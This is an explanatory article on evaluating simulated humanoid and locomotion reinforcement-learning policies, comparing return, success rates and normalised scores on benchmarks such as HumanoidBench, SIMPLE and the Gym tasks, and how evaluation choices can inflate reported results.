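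Dharna and colleagues include a clearer case from outside locomotion. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from firing. Replaying its behavior in the actual game would have exposed this at once. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two of the algorithms tested on HumanoidBench, also use learned models of their surroundings, but their scores come from the physics engine. Errors in the learned model can therefore lead to poor actions but can't raise the reported score.

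### Errors that survive the replay

A replay reveals an error only if the new simulation doesn't share it. This is a serious limitation because many simulators share ideas and some share code. MJX and MuJoCo Warp are versions of MuJoCo, and Isaac Lab and Newton can both run MuJoCo Warp. Genesis is a separate engine, but its contacts are soft in much the same way. Testing a policy in all of these is therefore a good check for programming mistakes but tests the contact model only weakly.

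| Error | A change that should reveal it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gained in long time steps | Shorter steps | Another engine with equally long steps |
| Solver stopped too early | More iterations | Another engine with an equally low limit |
| Contacts dropped at a limit | Higher limits, overflow warnings | Shorter steps |
| Weaker grip on the diagonal | A smooth friction cone | Shorter steps, or another engine with a pyramid |
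| Missing collision shapes | The full set of shapes | Any engine that loads the same simplified body |
| Ground that is too soft | Stiffer contact with shorter steps, or a real robot | Another engine with the same softness |

Matching results can also mislead when two errors cancel. Suppose faulty collision code reports contacts that don't exist, and a low limit on contacts happens to discard them. The simulation looks normal but fails when someone raises the limit to make it more accurate.

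Changing one part of the simulator at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a drop in performance. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, Newton can use contacts from either MuJoCo's collision detection or its own, with the same MuJoCo solver. A policy that walks well with one and falls with the other depends on how the software finds contacts. If the policy walks equally well with both but fails with more solver iterations, the cause is more likely to be in the forces the solver computes.

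## Success rates and task criteria in place of return

Return adds up partial credit, so a policy can score just as well under more accurate physics without ever finishing its task. Suppose a robot has to climb onto a ledge. At each of 1000 steps, it earns 0.7 for being upright, plus 0.3 if it is on the ledge, and a fall ends the episode. Policy A stands in front of the ledge for the whole episode. Policy B tries to climb at step 300, and either gets up and stays there or falls.

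| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return if the climb succeeds | – | 910 |
| Return if the robot falls | – | 210 |
| Success rate | 0% | 60% |
| Average return | 700 | 630 |

The policy that never climbs ranks first by return. Policy B would have to succeed 70 per cent of the time to match it. A designer could lower that figure by increasing the reward for reaching the ledge, but would have to guess in advance how often a good policy fails. Counting the episodes that end on the ledge doesn't require that guess.

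### Four ways to measure completion

Researchers mostly use four alternatives to return, and a robot can do well on any of them without doing the task.

| Measure | What it records | An undeserved good result |
|---|---|---|
| Binary success | Share of episodes that meet a stated condition | Diving over a finish line, if the condition is only to cross it |
| Distance completed | How far the robot gets along the course | Sliding along on its back |
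| Tracking error | Average gap between commanded and actual speed | Standing still when the commands are slow |
| Survival | Share of episodes without a fall | Standing still whatever the command |

Binary success is usually closest to what a reader wants to know, but it gives no credit for near misses. HumanoidBench's kitchen task has a similar limitation because its only reward is the number of subtasks completed, up to four. DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and SAC all averaged 0.0 on this task in tests by Sferrazza and colleagues, so the measure couldn't rank them.

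Distance completed is more informative than success rate for weak policies, because it separates a robot that falls after 1 metre from one that falls after 9. However, an average of 5 metres on a 10-metre course could mean that every run stopped halfway, or that half the runs finished and the others never started.

Measuring tracking error requires a rule for what happens after a fall, such as the one Li, Li and Hutter used on rough terrain. If the average covers only the time before the fall, a robot that follows its command closely for 2 seconds and then collapses gets an excellent score.

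Survival is the easiest of the four to achieve without doing the task. On HumanoidBench's high bar, the robot should swing until it is upside down above the bar. Sferrazza and colleagues report that it learned to hang on, which kept the episode going, but had difficulty rotating.

### Robots that survive and never succeed

In *TRACK-AND-COMPLETE*, Idrees and Choi (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on six tasks, each from one video of a person failing at the task. The policy first imitates the usable part of the person's motion. The imitation reward then fades out, leaving only the task reward, which is active throughout training. GPT-5 wrote the task rewards, but Idrees and Choi wrote the success criteria by hand to avoid biasing the evaluation. They also trained policies on the task reward alone.

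| Task | Survival, task reward only | Success, task reward only | Survival, with imitation | Success, with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Kick a ball into a goal | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Backflip | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 41.7% |
| Jump onto a box | 94.6% | 0% | 98.6% | 75.8% |
| Handstand | 100% | 0% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Walk along a log | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

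From the survival columns alone, imitation would appear to have made almost no difference. Only the log task is locomotion in the ordinary sense, so the table is better evidence about survival as a measure than about walking.

The zeros probably don't all have the same cause. In the log task, the reward terms for foot contact with the log, pelvis height and an upright body make up 0.55 of a total weight of 1, so a robot that stands motionless on the log can earn more than half of the reward. Like Policy A in the ledge example, it would earn this reward without succeeding, because success requires moving at least 1 metre along the log.

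In the target task, a robot that stands beside the target without kicking it earns at most 0.15. Kicking would earn it much more, so its failure looks more like an exploration problem than a reward exploit. Idrees and Choi also say that the task reward alone rarely leads a policy to the states it needs. They don't report returns, so readers can't check whether return would have ranked any of these policies wrongly.

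The backflip is a clearer mismatch between reward and criterion. Turning upside down has a weight of only 0.05 in the reward, but the criterion requires a full inversion before the landing. When the imitation phase ended early, even the policy trained with imitation jumped backwards and landed without flipping, which failed the task but lost only 5 per cent of the available reward.

The criteria also have gaps. As printed, the log criterion requires 1 metre of displacement along the log without falling, but doesn't require the robot to stay on it. A robot that stepped down and walked beside the log would pass, unless the checker treats stepping off as a fall. The handstand has to last only half a second, while most of the other final poses have to last 2 seconds. Handstand success peaked when imitation continued until about 6.7 seconds, by which time the recorded motion had already put the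 robot upside down on its hands.

### Success-normalised scores

Many papers on HumanoidBench report a number that sounds like a success rate but isn't one. The success-normalised score is

score = (return − random return) / (target return − random return)

where the random return is what a policy choosing random actions earns. Sferrazza and colleagues say only that their target lines "qualitatively indicate task success". The formula turns those rough guides into the value 1.

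TD-MPC2's published average return in the crawling task is 957.4, and the target is 700. That result is for the robot with hands, whose random return may differ from the 273 that Lyu and colleagues list for the robot without them. Any random return between 0 and 273 gives a normalised score between 1.37 and 1.60. A success rate cannot exceed 1, so the score is still a rescaled return.

Scores below 1 are as ambiguous as average distances. The range also varies between tasks. Calculated with the random returns for the robot without hands, the score for a perfect 1000 points is 1.43 in walking and 1.70 in crawling. Unless researchers cap scores at 1, excellent crawling can offset a failure on another task, so an average of 1 doesn't mean that the policy reached every target.

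Counting the episodes that reach the target return would be an improvement, but any loophole in the reward would also affect the count. In the crawling task, a robot that holds the right pose without moving can come within about 30 points of the target.

### How evaluation choices raise a score

HumanoidBench's two tables of original results show how much the choice between average and maximum returns matters. DreamerV3 passed the target in 3 of the 14 locomotion environments when judged by its average return, but in 8 when judged by its best episodes.

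The paper's appendix describes both tables as maximum episode returns, but the numbers in the lower-scoring table are labeled as averages in its caption. The caption is almost certainly right, since DreamerV3 scores 433 on the harder sitting task in that table and about 914 in the other.

Each result comes from only three training runs, and scores can differ widely between runs. DreamerV3 averaged 623 points for standing, with a standard deviation of 405. Two runs above 850 and one below 160 would produce those figures. If an algorithm learns a task in half of its runs, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three runs succeed and the same chance that all three fail. A paper could therefore present the task as solved or hopeless by chance.

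Selecting the best checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, has a milder effect. In *HumanoidMimicGen*, Lin, Mandlekar and colleagues (2026) saved five checkpoints, tested each in 100 episodes and reported the best result. If all five had a true success rate of 50 per cent, the best measured rate would average about 56 per cent, or about 63 per cent with 20 episodes each. Testing the selected checkpoint again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

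Comparisons can also mix evaluation rules. Lee and colleagues compared SimbaV2 with other methods using results from the original papers where these were available, and ran the released code otherwise. This avoids testing a badly tuned copy of another method, but results from different papers may differ in the number of runs or the rule for choosing a checkpoint.

A success threshold gives researchers more freedom to influence the reported result. Suppose a robot always stops 0.6 metres from its goal. Its success rate is 0 per cent if success means stopping within 0.5 metres and 100 per cent if it means stopping within 0.7 metres. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the results can report either figure.

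Time limits work the same way, and *HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to measure the effect. The team fine-tuned a vision-language model to operate a G1 by issuing one command at a time, such as where to walk or how low to crouch, and tested it on six tasks from SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark with binary checks. SIMPLE's official time limits suit policies that act many times a second, but this model stops to look between movements, so the team allowed 45 seconds for every task.

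| SIMPLE task | Official limit | Time taken in the middle 80% of successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a table and pick up a box | 16 s | 12.0–13.4 s |
| Walk to a low table and pick up a box | 16 s | 13.9–14.0 s |
| Pick up a box from a low table | 8 s | 16.1–16.3 s |
| Pick up a can | 27 s | 14.1–14.4 s |
| Carry a box to another table | 24 s | 30.7–32.0 s |
| Pass a box between the hands and put it down | 16 s | 29.8–38.0 s |

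The model in the table succeeded in 98.9 per cent of episodes. Under the official limits, nearly all of its successes in three of the six tasks would have come too late, and its overall success rate would have been roughly half. The team also rewrote the instructions. In one, they specified that the basket is on the table behind the robot, where the original has only "table2". When they had saved several checkpoints of a model, they reported the one that did best on SIMPLE.

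Lu and colleagues disclose all these choices and explain the longer limits. Nothing suggests they picked the limits to fit the results. Their figures still can't be compared directly with those of a policy tested under the official rules.

Checking only the final state causes a different problem, because it ignores how the robot got there. If success means standing at the bottom of a staircase, a robot that tumbles down and gets up again has succeeded. Idrees and Choi's backflip criterion avoids this by also requiring the robot to have been upside down at some point before landing. If success is instead checked continuously and checking stops at the first pass, a robot can succeed by lifting a box to the required height and dropping it a moment later. Idrees and Choi prevent this by requiring the robot to hold the final pose.

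### Nine tasks for a humanoid that walks and handles objects

HumanoidMimicGen includes a benchmark of nine tasks for a simulated G1, each with a binary success condition. Lin and colleagues train policies by imitation instead of reward. A person demonstrates each task once, software adapts the demonstration to 1,000 new layouts, and the policy learns to copy the results. They also tested a legless version of the robot whose body floats.

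| Task | What counts as success | Success with legs | Success without legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a box from the floor | Box reaches a target height | 97% | 100% |
| Push a button | Robot presses the button | 92% | 100% |
| Lift a box from a table | Box reaches a target height | 100% | 100% |
| Push a shelving cart | Cart is in a marked zone | 100% | 53% |
| Lift a drill | Drill reaches a target height | 100% | 100% |
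| Move a drill between tables | Drill is on the second table | 70% | 57% |
| Move a box from table to shelf | Box is on the shelf | 53% | 100% |
| Take a drill from a holder | Drill reaches a target height | 100% | 100% |
| Walk round a shelf and lift a drill | Drill reaches a target height | 87% | 100% |

The average is 89 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for an extended version of an earlier method that generates demonstrations and 48 per cent for policies trained on 100 human demonstrations. Choosing the best of five checkpoints can't explain such large gaps, especially since every method had the same advantage.

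A policy can't raise its score on this benchmark by standing around, because the success conditions give no partial credit. The conditions check the position of an object or a button, so the robot's movement matters only if it affects that position. They don't limit the robot's energy use, the force of its feet on the ground or collisions with a table on the way. The robot without legs averaged 90 per cent, slightly better than the one with legs, so the overall score barely measures the quality of the walking. In any case, a separate controller, trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, moves the legs.

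The success check also determines which demonstrations the policy learns from. Lin and colleagues generate demonstrations until 1,000 have passed, and discard the failures. If a clumsy lift that bangs the box against the table passes the check, it becomes an example to imitate. A loophole in a success criterion can therefore affect training even when there is no reward to exploit.

On the real robot, Lin and colleagues returned to partial credit. In one task, the robot scores 0.5 for lifting a box, 0.25 for walking to a cart and 0.25 for placing the box on it. Across four such tasks, adding simulated demonstrations to real ones raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.71. A robot that always lifted the box but never walked would average 0.5, as would one that completed the task in half its episodes and did nothing in the rest. Reporting the share of episodes that reached each stage would distinguish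 these two cases.

### Reporting a success rate

For a sound report, researchers fix the success criterion, the number of test episodes and the rule for choosing a checkpoint before testing. The criterion for the log task might require the robot to cover 1 metre within 20 seconds without either foot touching the ground beside the log, and then to stay upright for 2 seconds. If researchers later find a loophole in the criterion, they can correct it and publish the results under both versions.

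The test also needs conditions that the policy hasn't trained on, as in the harder second phase of MyoChallenge 2025. Lu and colleagues trained one model only on ten examples of each SIMPLE task. It succeeded in 95.0 per cent of SIMPLE episodes, but in only 18.8 per cent of episodes on HumanoidArena, another benchmark with binary checks. Before this training, the model had succeeded in 16.3 per cent of HumanoidArena episodes. Most of the SIMPLE tasks use the same cracker box. When the team removed the tool that measures the positions of objects, a model trained on these examples and on other tasks still succeeded in 80.6 per cent of SIMPLE episodes, probably because it had learned to judge the box's position from its appearance.

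A success rate from a few episodes needs a confidence interval. On a real G1, Lu and colleagues' model carried a box to another table in 13 of 20 attempts, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 43 to 82 per cent. It walked round obstacles to a goal in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 31 to 83 per cent, so the two results don't show that either task was easier. Telling apart two policies with success rates of 60 and 70 per cent takes about 350 episodes of each, which are much easier to run in simulation than on hardware.

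A measured success rate of zero still has a confidence interval. No successes in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent, whereas none in 1,000 rules out anything much above 0.3 per cent. Idrees and Choi don't say how many episodes they used to measure their rates of zero.

These intervals cover only one trained policy. To compare algorithms, researchers have to repeat the training and calculate the interval from the differences between runs. Lyu and colleagues give 95 per cent intervals for their average scores on each benchmark, but a narrow interval around a normalised return does not show that the robot did the task.

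Researchers should report a success rate alongside a measure of how the robot moved, such as energy per metre, the peak force on the feet as a multiple of body weight, or the share of steps in which a motor exceeds its real limits. They should compare these measures only where the robot succeeds, as MSK-Bench (Ou et al.) does.

In the log task, Idrees and Choi compared their single policy with two separately trained policies, the first for imitation and the second for finishing the task. They measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, on a normalised scale. When the second policy took over from the first, jerk rose from about 0.17 to 0.90. At the same point, the single policy's jerk rose from 0.30 to 0.42. A robot could lurch at every handover and still meet the criterion of 1 metre without a fall.

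## Why the Gym tasks are still used

The Gym locomotion tasks have no success criterion and no cap on speed, and their bodies don't match any real robot, but some researchers who develop learning algorithms still rely on them. Lee and colleagues tested SimbaV2 on all five Gym bodies in 2025, and Lyu and colleagues included Gym tasks in their 2026 tests of DR.Q, calling them a standard benchmark. Other researchers don't use them. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested SimbaV2's predecessor on 51 tasks, none of them from Gym, and Kim and colleagues left Gym out of their 2026 tests of agents that learn from camera images.

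The four papers show that using the Gym tasks is a choice, though they are too few to show how common the tasks are. Much the same team left the tasks out when testing SimBa and included them when testing SimbaV2.

### Published scores and recorded data

The best-supported explanation is that so many Gym scores already exist. In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues set SimbaV2 against 11 other algorithms that make at most two learning updates per simulated step. All 11 have Gym scores, but the table has no scores from other suites for four of them (TD3, TD3+OFE, TQC and CrossQ). Without the Gym tasks, the team would have had to drop those four or train them on other tasks.

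Reusing old scores also saves work. Lee and colleagues took the Gym results of eight of the 11 algorithms from two earlier papers. Lyu and colleagues reuse published results where they can, and they left BRO and some other algorithms out of one comparison because logged results were missing for some tasks. The availability of old results therefore affects which algorithms and tasks appear in a comparison.

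Copied scores can be hard to trace. Lee and colleagues cite the 2024 SimBa paper for SimBa's Gym scores, but none of that paper's 51 tasks are from Gym. The scores presumably come from separate runs of the released code.

Recorded data makes the old bodies even harder to replace. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings, without any trial and error of its own. D4RL, a 2020 collection of such recordings, includes data from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Lee and colleagues trained a version of SimbaV2 on nine of these datasets and compared it with nine earlier methods, again using published scores. If someone corrected the Walker2d body, the old recordings would no longer match its physics.

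### Cost and convenience

The Gym tasks' low compute requirements only partly explain why they are still used. Gym's HalfCheetah and the Control Suite's cheetah both have 17 numbers in each observation and 6 in each action, and Lee and colleagues trained for a million steps on both. Saving compute is a good reason to avoid HumanoidBench's two-day training runs with hands, or the extra computation of learning from images, but it isn't a reason to prefer Gym to the Control Suite's ordinary tasks.

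Researchers consider cost when they choose benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues give expense as one reason for not testing DR.Q on Atari games.

The Control Suite, MyoSuite and HumanoidBench also run on MuJoCo, so the price of the physics engine doesn't distinguish them from the Gym tasks either. Easy installation and reviewers' expectations may well matter, but there is little evidence that they do, and the SimBa tests suggest that researchers don't consider Gym scores mandatory.

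### Corrected versions and old scores

The Farama Foundation has released a fifth version of the tasks, v5, but Lee and colleagues used v4 in 2025, and Lyu and colleagues still refer to Hopper-v4 in 2026. Researchers who stay on an old version can still compare their results with old scores, but they also keep that version's mistakes.

The clearest mistake is the extra friction under one of Walker2d's feet. Comparisons within an old version are still fair in the sense that every algorithm controlled the same body. But an agent could learn to push off mainly from the foot with more grip, so part of its score may reflect how well it adapted to this error.

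Comparisons between versions are less reliable. Lee and colleagues normalise Gym returns so that a random policy gets 0 and TD3 gets 1, using 3946 as TD3's return on Walker2d. Suppose that giving both feet equal friction let every algorithm earn 10 per cent more. TD3 itself would then score 1.10 on the corrected task, and a new algorithm that was no better than TD3 would look like a 10 per cent improvement if judged by its score alone.

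A change to the survival bonus would usually matter much less. Under the Farama Foundation's current rule for Hopper, the agent gets the bonus only while its body is healthy. Also awarding it on the step when the body falls would add 1 point per failed episode, or 5 points in Humanoid. That is negligible for a trained policy, whose returns are in the thousands. It could matter slightly early in training, when episodes last only a few steps and the bonus makes up most of the return.

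The obvious remedy is to rerun the old algorithms on the new version, but retraining all 12 algorithms in the SimbaV2 comparison on Walker2d alone, with ten runs each, would take 120 training runs. Training only one or two familiar algorithms, such as TD3 and SAC, on both versions would take fewer. Publishing the differences in their scores would show roughly how much the correction matters, although other algorithms might respond differently.

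### What a normalised Gym score means

On Humanoid, a body that stands still for a whole episode does almost as well as TD3, the 2018 algorithm whose return is scored as 1. TD3 was a leading algorithm for some years, so a score of 1 on this task sounds better than it is. The table uses the random and TD3 returns that Lee and colleagues list, SimbaV2's results after a million steps, and the survival bonuses for a motionless body.

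| Task | Random policy | TD3 | SimbaV2 | Standing still | Standing still, normalised | SimbaV2, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −70 | 3,942 | 7,429 | about 1,000 | 0.27 | 1.87 |
| HalfCheetah | −289 | 10,574 | 12,022 | about 0 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| Hopper | 19 | 3,226 | 4,053 | about 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.26 |
| Humanoid | 120 | 5,165 | 10,545 | about 5,000 | 0.97 | 2.07 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 3,946 | 6,938 | about 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.76 |
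| Average | | | | | 0.36 | 1.62 |

An agent that never took a step in any of the five tasks would average 0.36, while PPO averages 0.45 in the same comparison. PPO's policies may still have run, because a body that runs and falls early can earn the same return as one that stands still. Similarly, TD3's 5,165 points on Humanoid could come from a figure that barely moved for 1000 steps or from one that ran well and fell about halfway through. Listing the return for standing still next to the random return would alert readers to this ambiguity and require no training.

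SimbaV2's scores are much higher than an agent would get by standing still. If its humanoid stayed upright for whole episodes, it averaged at least 4.4 metres per second. Its half-cheetah averaged between 12.0 and 12.6 metres per second, though the return doesn't show whether it was on its feet.

Because Gym scores have no upper limit, the Gym tasks also have a large influence on combined scores. At two learning updates per step, SimbaV2 averages 0.892 over 57 tasks, compared with 0.780 for SimBa. The five Gym tasks are 9 per cent of the tasks but account for more than a third of that gain. The 21 easier Control Suite tasks contribute almost nothing, because SimBa already scored 0.864 on them and SimbaV2 scored 0.874.

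### Parts of the successor suites

Researchers who adopt the newer suites often use only part of them, so a suite's name can be misleading. MyoSuite now has a leg model, but the ten MyoSuite tasks in the SimBa and SimbaV2 tests all use the hand, which turns a key, holds an object, twirls a pen, takes up a pose or reaches for a point, with either a fixed or a random goal. SimBa's average success rate of 74 per cent on these tasks therefore measures control of 39 hand muscles, not walking. The random pose task also can't distinguish the algorithms, because all six in the SimBa comparison had a success rate of zero on it.

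The Control Suite average is also less about walking than its reputation suggests. Only eight of the 21 easier tasks in the SimbaV2 tests involve legged bodies. Most of the others involve balancing poles, swinging pendulums, reaching, or turning objects.

Both teams removed the robot's hands from HumanoidBench, reasoning that locomotion doesn't need them. This is reasonable, but it makes the benchmark very different. The table compares TD-MPC2's average returns with hands, reported by Sferrazza and colleagues, to its returns without hands, reported by Lee and colleagues, both at about 2 million steps.

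| Task | With hands | Without hands | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 782 | about 815 | 700 |
| Run | 93 | about 790 | 700 |
| Hurdle | 46 | about 700 | 700 |
| Pole | 226 | about 885 | 700 |
| Stair | 70 | about 280 | 700 |

On the hurdles task, TD-MPC2 reached the target when the humanoid had no hands but made no useful progress when it had them. The comparison is rough because the SimBa tests also held each command for two steps, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A paper that reports "HumanoidBench" scores without saying whether the humanoid had hands could mislead readers more than one that uses the wrong version of Walker2d.

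The returns without hands are converted figures. The SimBa results list 1,165 for TD-MPC2 on walking, which can't be a raw return because the maximum is 1,000. The values appear to be success-normalised scores multiplied by 1,000. SimBa's actual return on running was about 520, below the 700-point target, but its listed score of 741 would be above the target if misread as a return.

Not everyone is so selective. Lyu and colleagues reported separate HumanoidBench results with and without hands.

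### The case for keeping them

Reda and colleagues explain that ready-made tasks such as Gym's fix the simulated world and the reward, so researchers can concentrate on the algorithm and compare it with others on equal terms. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether a simulated body such as the half-cheetah could exist in reality.

The SimbaV2 experiments show that the Gym tasks can also reveal faults that have little effect on Control Suite scores. When Lee and colleagues removed the part of SimbaV2 that rescales rewards, its average fell by 14 per cent in Gym but by less than 3 per cent on the easier Control Suite tasks. Replacing its method of estimating future returns with a simpler one lowered the Gym average by 17 per cent and the average on the same Control Suite tasks by under 1 per cent. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variation in Gym rewards. An algorithm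 tuned only on rewards between 0 and 1 might fail on a new problem with larger ones.

Conversely, removing SimbaV2's limit on estimated returns made no difference in Gym but lowered the Control Suite average by about 6 per cent. The two suites therefore seem to test different things, though the smaller differences in scores are uncertain because these figures come from three training runs per task.

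Even the simplest bodies can expose an algorithm's weakness. Lyu and colleagues believe DR.Q is the first algorithm to average more than 700 points within a million steps on the Control Suite's running dog, which has 38 motor commands. Yet they list Hopper, which has three, among DR.Q's weak results, and suggest that using the same settings for every benchmark may be the cause.

### The case for retiring them

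A high Gym score is not good evidence of motor skill. The most direct evidence for this comes from Reda and colleagues, whose walker scored 2459 from its usual starting poses but only 10 when they drew its starting joint angles from the full range. A hopper's score fell from 2300 to 326. These were Bullet versions of the tasks, and the widest starts are hard for any policy, since even a walker trained on them scored only 585. But a walker that had learned to walk in any general sense should have kept more than 0.5% of its original score.

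A high Gym score is also a poor guide to how an algorithm will do elsewhere. The table shows averages from Lee and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Gym | Control Suite, easier tasks | Control Suite, dog and humanoid | MyoSuite hand | HumanoidBench without hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| TD7 | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
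| SimBa | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SimbaV2 | 1.62 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

TD7 scores nearly as well as SimbaV2 and far better than SAC on Gym, but no better than SAC on HumanoidBench and clearly worse than SAC on the hand tasks. This may be because its developers tuned it on Gym. The scores come from several papers with different numbers of runs, so small gaps mean little, but TD7's drop is too large to dismiss.

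The newer suites can also replace some of what Gym offers. HumanoidBench separates SimBa from SimbaV2 about as well as Gym does. Its rewards stay between 0 and 1 per step in most locomotion tasks, and its episodes can also end early after a fall. On the Control Suite's hopping task, SimbaV2 averages only 290 points out of 1000, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

The main reason to keep running the Gym tasks for now is that none of these suites replaces the old scores. The tasks are useful for checking whether a change to an algorithm helps, provided that researchers name the version and report the return for each task, but claims about walking need a different test.
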